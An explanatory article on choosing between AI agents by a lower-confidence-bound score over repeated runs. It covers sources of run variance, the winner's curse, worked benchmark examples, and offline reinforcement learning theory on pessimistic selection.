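# Choosing between AI agents by the lower confidence bound of repeated runs

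## What is a lower-bound score, and why are agents run more than once?

A lower-bound score is a number for comparing AI agents when their test results are noisy. To get it, an evaluator runs each agent several times, averages the scores, and subtracts a margin that grows with the uncertainty of that average. The agent with the highest lower-bound score ranks first. Evaluators use repeated runs and a margin because an agent often scores differently when it attempts the same task again, so the version that looks best after one run, or even three, may rank first by chance.

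An agent here means a language model that acts by running commands, editing files or calling a search tool, then reads the result and chooses its next step. It works inside a harness, which *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes as the program that controls what reaches the model, which tools it may use and when it continues. Some researchers call this a "scaffold". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, treats the agent as the model and harness together. That is the right unit for choosing because teams mostly choose between whole versions, such as one model with two different prompts or one harness with two different models. Each version being compared is a candidate. A run (or rollout) is one complete attempt by a candidate at a task, or at a fixed set of tasks, that ends in a score.

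### Why identical runs differ

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the causes of variation between runs by where they enter the system. The most familiar cause is in the language model, which normally picks each token (a word or fragment of a word) at random from probabilities it computes. In a chatbot this may only change the wording, but an agent's text becomes an action, which changes what the agent sees next and so affects every later choice. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions, with only three tools available, and counted between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model.

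In practice, outputs differ between runs even when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is 0 and the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user can neither see nor control. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum. Occasionally the difference is enough to change which token is most probable.

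Other causes lie outside the model, such as when a web page changes, a database returns something new, or a request times out and the harness retries. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of tasks on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark were failing on the company's cluster because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Staff also had the impression that pass rates varied with the time of day, but they did not measure this.

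The same post reports that lifting all limits on memory and processor use raised the Terminal-Bench score by 6 percentage points over strict enforcement. Such a change shifts every run in the same direction, so averaging more runs won't remove its effect. The evaluator has to test all candidates under the same limits instead. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's calibration method and gave every task a flat eight-hour limit, and they saw fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

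An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

### From run scores to a ranking

Suppose there are K candidates, each run n times. A candidate's true mean is the average score it would reach over unlimited runs, and the average of its n actual scores estimates that mean. Two other quantities describe the noise, and people often confuse them.

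The standard deviation, s, measures how much single runs differ from one another. To compute it, take each score's distance from the mean, square the distances, add them, divide by n − 1, and take the square root. More runs pin s down better but do not make it smaller, because it is a property of the candidate. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean. For independent runs the estimate is s/√n, which does shrink: four times as many runs halve it. The lower-bound score is then

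mean − λ · s/√n

where λ (lambda) is a multiplier that the evaluator picks. With λ = 0 there is no penalty and the method reduces to ranking by the mean.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents optimize programs, gives raw scores for eight agents over three rounds, each round being one run of every task. Three of the eight finished close together. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 19.23, 20.07 and 22.84, for a mean of 20.71. Its distances from that mean are −1.48, −0.64 and +2.13. Their squares add up to 7.14; half of that is 3.57, and the square root gives s = 1.89. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 1.09. At λ = 1.645 the penalty is 1.79 and the lower-bound score 18.92. The same steps for the other two give:

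| Candidate | Run scores | Mean | s | Standard error | λ = 1 | λ = 1.645 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.23, 20.07, 22.84 | 20.71 | 1.89 | 1.09 | 19.62 | 18.92 | 18.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.47, 19.78, 21.70 | 20.32 | 1.21 | 0.70 | 19.62 | 19.17 | 18.92 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.29, 19.92, 14.22 | 17.81 | 3.12 | 1.80 | 16.01 | 14.84 | 14.20 |

Flash's mean score is 0.40 points higher than Pro's. With the penalty at λ = 1, the two DeepSeek models' scores are equal to two decimals. At λ = 1.645, the penalty breaks the near-tie in Pro's favour because its three runs varied less. This does not show that Pro is the better agent. The standard error of the difference between the two means is about 1.3 points, more than three times the gap, so the data provide little evidence about which agent is better.

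What a given λ promises is easiest to state under two ideal conditions: the sample mean follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true mean, and the evaluator knows the standard error exactly. The lower-bound score then lies below the true mean unless the sample mean has overshot by more than λ standard errors. For one candidate, fixed in advance, that gives:

| λ | Chance that the true mean is above the lower-bound score | Chance that the score is too high |
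|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | about 1 in 6 |
| 1.645 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 97.7% | about 1 in 44 |

The percentage in the middle column is the bound's coverage, which is how often the bound falls at or below the true mean. The familiar 95% for "two standard errors" applies to an interval with two ends, which can miss the true mean on either side, whereas a lower bound is wrong only when it is too high. With three or five runs, s is a rough estimate, and real coverage can be well below these figures.

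### How far scores move on a large benchmark

The largest direct measurement comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a real issue from a software project and automated tests check whether it succeeded. The study tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two harnesses, the team's own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at both its recommended temperature and temperature 0, for a total of twelve configurations. Ten runs of each configuration on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories, each the full record of one attempt at one task.

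The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
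| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run per system, but two runs of the same system can differ by that much.

The standard deviation across runs never fell when the temperature was set to 0. It rose in four of the six pairings, and it exceeded 1.5 points in three of the six temperature-0 configurations. The switch also lowered DeepSWE-preview's performance by 11 to 15 points, so an evaluator who made it to reduce noise would be measuring a different and much worse agent.

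Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where repeated runs first diverged. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of the trajectory. In one example, two temperature-0 runs of Qwen3-32B on a change to the web framework Django matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to "search" for the relevant class and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. The first then looked inside a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

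These are not the strongest models of late 2026, but newer ones also vary between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks and got a mean of 90.82% with a standard deviation of 1.79 points. Counting only full credit as success, 42 tasks succeeded in every run and six failed in every run. Chance can affect more tasks when a mid-range model takes a test well matched to its ability. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times over 32 test points, and 16 of them passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall score still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because gains and losses on separate tasks partly cancel.

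How many runs, then, does it take to see a real improvement? For two candidates with the same standard deviation σ and a true gap Δ between them, Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula

n ≥ 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² · σ²/Δ²

where z₁ = 1.96 holds false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist. With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Halving the gap quadruples the bill. The answer also depends heavily on σ: a 1-point gain needs 8 runs at the lowest standard deviation they observed (0.7) and 51 at the highest (1.8).

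The formula assumes that scores are roughly normal. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a normality test, but this is mild support at best, because the test has little power with only ten runs. Whole-benchmark pass rates are also more likely to be roughly normal than scores on fewer tasks, because each is an average over 500 tasks.

With σ = 1.5 and three runs, the standard error is 0.87 points. At λ = 1.645, the penalty is about 1.4 points, a large part of the 2-to-3-point improvement that people typically hope to find.

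### Three uses of the score

Evaluators put the lower-bound score to three different jobs, and a λ that suits one of them need not suit the others.

When someone ranks K candidates to pick one, only the order matters, so deducting the same amount from every score changes nothing. The error to avoid is ranking a worse candidate first, which happens easily. When Mehta repeatedly drew one run per question for each of the four models, 29.3% of the draws put the models in a different order from the full data.

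Switching to a new agent takes effort that keeping the current one doesn't, so the new agent should have to be shown to be better. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on a single run. After three repeats of each, the lead was 0.0035, with a 95% interval that included zero. One unusually low score for the other configuration had produced nearly all of the original lead. A single run can also hide a real improvement. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three agents 52 times each on a smaller and a larger model from one family. The larger model was better by seven standard errors, but comparing one run of each favoured the smaller model 28% of the time.

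The choice between an incumbent agent and a challenger can depend on what the penalty applies to. *RecurSciBench* (2026) reports scores for the research agent EvoScientist of 0.5053 in its initial state (the incumbent) and 0.5090 in an evolved state (the challenger), with standard errors of 0.0058 and 0.0035. With λ = 1, if both scores are penalized, the challenger wins by 0.5055 to 0.4995, partly because the incumbent's noisier results give it a larger penalty. If only the challenger is penalized, it still wins, but by 0.5055 to 0.5053. If the penalty applies to the difference, which is 0.0037 with a standard error of about 0.0068 (treating the two sets of runs as independent), the lower bound is −0.0031 and the incumbent stays. Only this last method tests whether the challenger is better than the incumbent. Penalizing each score separately can make a noisy incumbent easier to replace, even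 though the penalty is meant to make the choice more cautious.

Someone reporting a cautious figure for an agent doesn't need to compare it with another. They want to state a level of performance that the agent very probably reaches, so the bound's purpose is coverage. For example, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report the chance of getting at least one rule-abiding program from three attempts as "at least 99.88%", the lower end of a 95% bound they obtained by resampling their runs.

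Anyone who calculates a lower-bound score from published results has to check whether the number after the ± sign is a standard error or a standard deviation. *RecurSciBench* reports the standard error, which can be multiplied by λ directly, while *cua-speedrun* reports the standard deviation, which the reader must first divide by √5 to get the standard error. At λ = 1.645, the lower-bound score for GPT-6 Astra is 89.5%, but leaving out the division would give 87.9%.

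## How does the penalty guard against a single lucky run?

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 equally good candidates, each with a true mean score of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across single runs. After one run each, the top score will average about 0.69 through luck alone. With four runs each, the highest mean will still average about 0.59.

### The winner's curse

The best of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the true value of what it measures, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect when someone ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out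 to zero.

If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the overstatement, measured in standard errors, depends only on the number of candidates. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's values for up to ten candidates. The last two columns apply these values, and the value for 20 candidates, to the example above.

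| Candidates | Overstatement, in standard errors | Best single run | Best four-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.556 | 0.528 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.585 | 0.542 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.616 | 0.558 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.654 | 0.577 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.687 | 0.593 |

Going from 10 candidates to 20 adds only a third of a standard error. Going from one run to four halves the whole overstatement.

The winner's curse holds even when the estimates aren't normally distributed or the candidates aren't equally good. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate (which may be the winner itself), while its true value is at most as high. The difference between estimate and true value, estimate minus true value, is therefore at least as large for the winner as for the best candidate. For the best candidate this difference averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased, so for the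 winner it averages zero or more.

The winner's score is overstated most when the candidates are equally good. When one candidate is far ahead, it usually wins on merit, and its own estimate is unbiased. With three candidates, the overstatement falls from 0.85 standard errors when they are equal to 0.54 when they are spaced one standard error apart, and the best candidate then wins 73% of the time. At a spacing of two standard errors, the overstatement is 0.21 and the best candidate wins 92% of the time. The 2006 article mistakenly gave the two smaller overstatements as 0.22 and 0.05. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation and published a correction, in which the overstatement shrinks much more slowly as the candidates separate.

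Errors that all candidates share do not contribute to the winner's curse. If a server problem lowers every candidate's score by three points, the ranking stays the same. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of the error is shared when a language model rewrites its own instructions and each rewrite is compared with the current version on the same test items. Only 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to one rewrite.

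Even with only one challenger, the measured gain is biased upward if the evaluator keeps the challenger only when it scores better than the incumbent. Hu and Tang calculate that a challenger that is truly worse by one standard error passes about one time in six, and that in those cases its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

### How large the curse is in practice

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect for trip-planning agents in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*. A language model repeatedly proposed changes to the agent's harness, and the team scored each candidate on 48 tasks. The standard deviation between runs was 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated an upper limit on the expected overstatement by multiplying the standard error by √(2 ln K), where K is the number of candidates. For 10 to 30 candidates, the limit is 0.05–0.06 with one run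 each and 0.025–0.030 with four. If the candidates were equally good and the errors normal, the exact figures would be about 0.035–0.047 and 0.018–0.023. Either way, one run per candidate would have been too few for the larger of their two main models, because its score rose by just 0.085 over the whole search.

Errors can be much larger when the test itself is small. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, models generated four rewrites of the instructions at a time and kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the selection used 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points, depending on the setting. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. When they started a newer model from instructions that were already good, the loops with 16 items reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, while held-out accuracy changed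 by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Most of this noise comes from the choice of the few test items. The loop reused the same 16 items every time, so repeating runs on them would not have removed it. Hu and Tang expect the excess to be larger still for agents, whose runs add noise of their own.

In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the top-scoring candidate for an agent's harness as the one with the most favourable noise. They compared two ways of searching for a better harness on five benchmarks, and all ten selected harnesses had a lower pass rate on held-out tasks than on the tasks used to select them. This drop is weaker evidence that luck alone is responsible, because a harness can also improve in ways that help only on the tasks it was tuned on.

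The curse can also distort public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing 20 private versions raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing.

### What one lucky run does to the lower-bound score

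A lucky run that scores far above the others raises the mean, but it also raises the standard error and therefore the penalty. To compare the two effects in a simple case, suppose n − 1 runs score b and one lucky run scores b + M. The mean is then b + M/n.

For the standard error, n − 1 runs lie M/n below the mean and the lucky run lies (n − 1)M/n above it. The squared distances add up to

(n − 1)·M²/n² + (n − 1)²·M²/n² = (n − 1)·M²/n

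Dividing by n − 1 gives a variance of M²/n, so s = M/√n. Dividing by √n once more gives a standard error of exactly M/n, the same amount by which the lucky run raised the mean. The lower-bound score is therefore

b + (1 − λ)·M/n

If a candidate scores 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90 in four runs, its mean is 0.60 and its standard error is 0.10. Ranking by the mean gives it a score of 0.60. Subtracting λ standard errors lowers the score to 0.55 at λ = 0.5 and to 0.50 at λ = 1, the same score it would get if the lucky run had matched the other three. At λ = 2, the score falls to 0.40.

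Real runs never agree exactly, but the penalty still guards against a single lucky run. Let d be the distance from the best run to the mean of the others. The best run raises the overall mean by d/n, and the standard error is always at least d/n, since any disagreement among the other runs only adds to it. So when λ is at least 1, the lower-bound score can't be higher than the mean of the runs without the best one. In the *Accelerate Bench* scores in the previous section, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lead in the mean came almost entirely from its best round. Without their best rounds, Flash averages 19.65 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averages 19.63, and both had a lower-bound score of 19.62 at λ = 1.

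The same limit applies when an evaluator penalizes the score difference between a challenger and an incumbent. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026), a paper on automated search for better algorithms, runs both versions under the same random conditions and records the difference each time. The challenger replaces the incumbent if the mean difference exceeds one standard error, which amounts to λ = 1. The challenger fails this test if the differences average zero or less without the largest one, however large that one is.

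The penalty guards against one lucky run but is much less effective against two. If two of the four runs in the example had scored 0.90, the mean would be 0.70, the standard error about 0.115, and the lower-bound score at λ = 1 about 0.585. To discount both runs, an evaluator would need a λ of about 1.7.

### When a better result lowers the score

When λ is above 1, the formula can rank a candidate below one that did no better in any run. At λ = 2, for example, a candidate with runs of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90 ranks below one that scored 0.50 four times.

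Derrick, Broad and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of an Extreme Observation in a Paired Samples Design*, call this the extreme observation paradox. They studied the t-statistic, which is the mean difference divided by its standard error. A lower bound on the difference is above zero exactly when t is greater than λ, so their results apply to comparing a challenger with an incumbent. In their example, five differences are 8, 10, 0, 3 and 6, and the sixth varies. The t-statistic is 2.87 when the sixth difference is 1, rises to 3.84 when it is 7, and falls to 1.95 when it is 37. At λ = 2, the challenger therefore passes if it wins the sixth comparison by 1 point but fails if it wins by 37. As the sixth difference grows without limit, t approaches 1, which is why λ = 1 is the dividing line.

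For a candidate's lower-bound score, the turning point comes when the best run exceeds the mean of the others by

s′ · √( n(n − 2) / ((n − 1)(λ² − 1)) )

where s′ is the standard deviation of the other n − 1 runs and n is at least 3. Beyond that distance, any further improvement in the best run lowers the score. With five runs the distance is about 1.5 times s′ at λ = 1.645 and 1.1 times s′ at λ = 2. These are ordinary distances. With normally distributed scores, the best of five runs lies on average 1.45 true standard deviations above the mean of the other four, so at λ = 2 most candidates' best runs are already past the turning point. With λ at 1 or below there is no turning point, and a better run never lowers the score.

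Whether this paradox is a fault depends on which error the evaluator most wants to avoid. Wisler and Ghosh (2026), in *Outliers (typically) cannot cause type I errors in one-sample/paired t-tests*, find it partly reassuring. They add an observation to ten others whose mean is one standard deviation above zero. The new observation raises t the most if it lies 0.9 standard deviations above that mean, and by their formula it lowers t once it lies more than about 3.2 above. They conclude that a single outlier can produce a false positive in a standard t-test only in samples of about 15 or more, and only when the average effect is at most half a standard deviation. Agent evaluations usually have far fewer runs than that. However, a challenger with a real but occasional large advantage can fail the test because of its best result. An unlucky run can also lower the bound more than a lucky one can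 raise it, because it both lowers the mean and increases the penalty. This matters most for agents with rare but severe failures.

### A candidate with only one run

The penalty can't be calculated from a single run. The sample standard deviation divides by n − 1, which is zero when n is 1, and one score gives no information about how much scores vary. A program that divides by n instead returns a standard deviation of zero. That is worse than an error message, because the candidate with the least evidence then gets no penalty and can rank first on one lucky run.

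An evaluator can require a minimum number of runs before a candidate may compete. Calculating s takes at least two runs, but two give a very poor estimate. Alternatively, the evaluator can estimate s by pooling data from the other candidates. For each candidate with at least two runs, the evaluator adds up the squared distances from that candidate's own mean. The evaluator then adds these totals together, divides by the total number of runs minus the number of candidates, and takes the square root. For the three *Accelerate Bench* agents in the previous section, the totals are 7.14, 2.92 and 19.53, which sum to 29.59. Dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives a pooled standard deviation of 2.22.

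Pooling makes sense if the candidates vary by similar amounts from run to run. Tian and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.023, the median over 26 sets of repeated runs, and treated any difference below 0.035 between two four-run means as noise. That threshold is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference for a typical pair of candidates, but it would be only about 1.2 if both candidates varied as much as the most variable set, which had a standard deviation of 0.042.

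With a pooled standard deviation, the penalty works for comparing candidates that have had very different numbers of runs. Suppose the pooled value is 0.15 and λ = 1. A new candidate scores 0.80 on its only run, and an older one averages 0.72 over ten runs.

| Candidate | Runs | Mean | Standard error | Lower-bound score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Older | 10 | 0.72 | 0.047 | 0.67 |

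Ranking by mean puts the new candidate first, while ranking by the lower-bound score puts the older one first. The order changes at λ = 0.78. The calculation shows that the evidence for the older candidate's level of performance is stronger, but doesn't establish that it is the better candidate. Shrinkage, which pulls noisy means towards a prior average, is another way to discount the single run.

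The penalty discounts a single lucky run because ranking by mean score favours the agents that have been tested least. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, cites a count of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools in which six came from the smallest 3% of schools, four times what their share would predict. A small school's average varies more from year to year, so it reaches both the top and the bottom more often.

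Arbuzov also gives an extreme case from auctions, in which ten bidders estimate the value of an item that is worth the same to all of them. One bidder knows the value exactly and wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. The same would happen with ten equally good agents if the evaluator had measured one exactly and the other nine with equal noise. Under mean ranking, the well-measured agent almost never comes first. With a penalty of λ standard errors, it wins whenever none of the other nine is overestimated by more than that amount. That happens 21% of the time at λ = 1, 63% at λ = 1.645 and 81% at λ = 2. An unbiased choice among ten equal agents would pick it 10% of the time, which requires a λ of about 0.75. The usual multipliers therefore overcorrect, replacing the poorly tested agents' advantage with a large advantage for the well-tested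 one.

### Lowering the figure and changing the order

The penalty can correct an inflated score and can change which candidate ranks first, but it may do one without the other.

When every candidate has the same number of runs and the evaluator uses a pooled standard deviation, the penalty lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, so the same candidate wins. In the example of 20 equal candidates with four runs each, the standard error is 0.05, and the winner's average score falls from 0.593 to 0.543 at λ = 1 and to 0.511 at λ = 1.645. The average is still above the true mean of 0.50 at the larger λ because a λ that gives 95% coverage for one candidate chosen in advance does not correct for picking the best of 20. Removing the overstatement on average would take a λ of 1.87, and the required value grows with the number of candidates.

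*Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between treatments in randomized experiments, judges a choice by its regret, the amount lost by not choosing the best option. With 20 equally good candidates, the winner's four-run mean is too high by 0.093, but regret is zero because no choice is better than another. Subtracting the same penalty from every candidate's mean reduces the overstatement but can never reduce regret, because the same candidate still wins.

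An evaluator who only wants an accurate score for the winner can also measure it again. Tian and colleagues ran each newly accepted harness four more times and used the new mean as the baseline for the next round. *Network World Models* likewise re-evaluates the current best algorithm in every round, so that one favourable result does not become the baseline for later challengers.

The penalty can change the order of the candidates only if it differs between them, because they have either different numbers of runs or separate values of s. At λ = 1.645, separate values of s put DeepSeek-V4-Pro ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 19.17 to 18.92. Using the pooled value of 2.22 instead subtracts 2.11 points from each and puts Flash back ahead, by 18.60 to 18.21. Separate values are better if Pro really is steadier, but three runs of each agent are too few to tell.

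## When does the penalty change the choice, and is the change right?

Suppose candidate A has a higher mean score than candidate B. Writing SE for the standard error, the lower-bound score ranks B first when

mean(B) − λ·SE(B) > mean(A) − λ·SE(A)

which rearranges to

mean(A) − mean(B) < λ · (SE(A) − SE(B))

The penalty reverses the order only if the leader has the larger standard error and its lead is smaller than λ times the gap between the two standard errors. Dividing the lead by that gap gives the λ at which the order changes. In the *Accelerate Bench* scores, DeepSeek-V4-Flash leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.397 and has a standard error 0.393 larger, so the order changes at λ = 1.01.

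With n runs of each candidate, the right-hand side is λ·(s(A) − s(B))/√n. This is zero when the standard deviations are equal, so the penalty then never changes the order. If the standard deviations are equal but the numbers of runs differ, the penalty can only move a candidate with more runs ahead of one with fewer. In every case the right-hand side shrinks as runs accumulate, so the two rankings eventually agree unless the true means are equal.

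### A reversal goes against the odds

The penalty overturns A's lead over B only when the lead is smaller than λ(SE(A) − SE(B)). SE(A) − SE(B) is never larger than the standard error of the difference, √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²), which is the usual measure for judging a lead. So the penalty can only overturn a lead of less than λ standard errors of the difference. When λ is about 1, noise could easily have produced a lead that small.

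Still, if the evaluator has only the scores and the errors are roughly normal, A is more likely to have the higher true mean. For Flash, the chance is about 62% if both standard errors are accurate. Every reversal therefore selects the candidate that is less likely to be better, judging by the scores alone. To justify a reversal, the evaluator needs either more information about the candidates or a goal other than picking the probable best.

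One such reason is the size of a possible mistake. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to public spending programmes, comparing them by estimated benefit per dollar of net cost. Among programmes for adults over 25, a package of support services has the highest estimate, 1.39, with a standard error of 1.11. Medicaid for single adults is estimated at 1.16, with a standard error of 0.04. Medicaid ranks above the support package once λ exceeds 0.21, although by the calculation used for Flash the package still has a 58% chance of being better. With the paper's multiplier of about 3.2, the package's lower bound is −2.14, so the data are consistent with a very poor return. The paper's rule, which can split a budget, gives 97% to Medicaid.

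### What theory guarantees about a choice from fixed data

Most of the theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to make good decisions from a fixed record of past results. Its simplest problem has the same form as choosing an agent. Each of K options has some number of noisy scores, and the task is to pick the option with the highest true mean.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study rules that rank each option by

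mean + α/√n

where n is that option's own number of runs. A negative α gives a lower-bound score, which the field calls pessimistic. Zero gives mean ranking, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty. The analysis assumes the same limit on noise for every option, so the adjustment depends only on the run counts. When these are equal, all the rules make the same choice.

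The team first proves a limit that no rule can beat. Number the options from fewest runs to most, so that n₁ is the smallest count. For any rule, there is some set of true means for which its expected regret is at least

c · max over m of √( max(1, ln m) / nₘ )

where c is a fixed constant. Taking m = 1 gives c/√n₁: if the least-tested option might be either the best or a poor one, a few runs can't settle which. The second result is an upper limit. For any α between −√(2 ln(K/δ)) and +√(2 ln(K/δ)), expected regret never exceeds

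12 · √( ln(K/δ) / n₁ )

where δ is a number that shrinks as n₁ grows. The two limits differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor. Judged by the worst case, then, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are equally good.

The result is little help in estimating the loss after a handful of runs. With ten options, the upper limit falls below 1, the full range of the true means, only when the least-tested option has about 440 runs. But the result does show that worst-case regret gives no reason to prefer a lower bound to a plain mean.

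### The cases each rule wins

For each rule, Xiao and colleagues also derive a limit that depends on the options at hand. They number the options from best to worst. Δᵢ is how far option i falls short of the best, and wᵢ = √(2 ln(K/δ)/nᵢ) is a margin for its uncertainty, where δ is now a small number that the analyst picks. Each rule's limit is δ plus the lowest value that its formula below gives for any option i.

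| Rule | Limit on regret | Low when |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Δᵢ + 2wᵢ | one good option has many runs |
| Neutral | Δᵢ + wᵢ + the largest w among options worse than i | a good option and all those below it have many runs |
| Optimistic | Δᵢ + twice the largest w among options worse than i | all the options below a good one have many runs |

Suppose every option's true mean lies within its own margin of its estimate. Then choosing the option with the highest lower bound gives a true mean that falls short of the best option's by at most twice the best option's margin, however noisy the others are. This is because the chosen option's true mean is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound, and that is at most twice the best option's margin below its true mean. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that the same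 argument works for comparisons with an option other than the best. If the best option has very few runs, a slightly worse one with many runs still limits the loss.

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove a similar result using standard errors. Their limit on regret depends on the largest standard error of any option when there is no penalty, but only on the best option's standard error when the penalty is large enough. If the best option is also the noisiest, the two limits are the same, so the penalty doesn't improve the limit.

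Simulations by Xiao and colleagues confirm that the best rule depends on the number of options and how the runs are divided among them. With 100 options, the pessimistic rule did best when most runs had gone to the best option or the tenth best. The optimistic rule did best when the top option, or the top ten, had very few runs and the rest had many. With two options and unequal run counts, each of these rules won in half the cases. When a random half or quarter of the options were well tested, the pessimistic rule's share of wins approached 100% as the number of options grew.

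That last result holds because the optimistic rule has the lower limit only if the well-tested options are exactly the worst ones. If five of ten options are well tested and those five are chosen at random, the chance of this is 1 in 252. In agent development, however, runs aren't distributed at random. When a search keeps improving an agent, the newest version has the fewest runs and is often better than its predecessors, which is close to the worst arrangement for the pessimistic rule.

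No rule does nearly as well as possible in every case. For example, a rule that picks the second of two options unless the first leads by a wide margin will almost never err when the second is better. An even-handed rule errs many times more often in that case, but the biased rule does badly when the first option is better. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule there are cases in which another reasonable rule has far lower regret, and that the ratio of the two regrets grows without limit as runs accumulate.

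They do find one criterion that favours pessimism. It divides a rule's regret in each case by how hard it is to estimate the best option's true mean, even for someone who already knows which option is best. The pessimistic rule keeps this ratio within a constant times √ln(total runs), while some sequences of run counts push the ratio for the neutral and optimistic rules beyond any such limit. Pessimism wins largely because this weighting sets a stricter standard where the best option is well measured, which is where pessimism does well. The criterion therefore supports a penalty only for evaluators who have a reason to weight cases that way.

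### How many runs went to the best candidate

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, judge lower bounds more favourably. Their coverage coefficient, C\*, is 1 divided by the share of runs expected to go to the best option. If the best of ten options gets a tenth of the runs, C\* is 10. With N runs, the lower-bound rule's expected regret is of order √(C\*/N), ignoring logarithms. Since N/C\* is the expected number of runs of the best option, this bound again depends on how well that option is measured.

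Mean ranking has no such protection. In one of the team's examples, the best option always scores 0.5, and the others score 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If a weaker option has a single run and it succeeds, its mean is 1 and it ranks first. The team shows that for any total of 500 runs or more, there is a problem where over 90% of runs are expected to go to the best option and mean ranking still loses almost 0.3 on average.

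This is consistent with the tie that Xiao and colleagues found. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) explain in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* that Rashidinejad and colleagues hold the coverage coefficient fixed when they look for the worst case, while Xiao and colleagues don't. Fixing it rules out problems in which the best option has hardly any runs, which are where a lower bound does worst.

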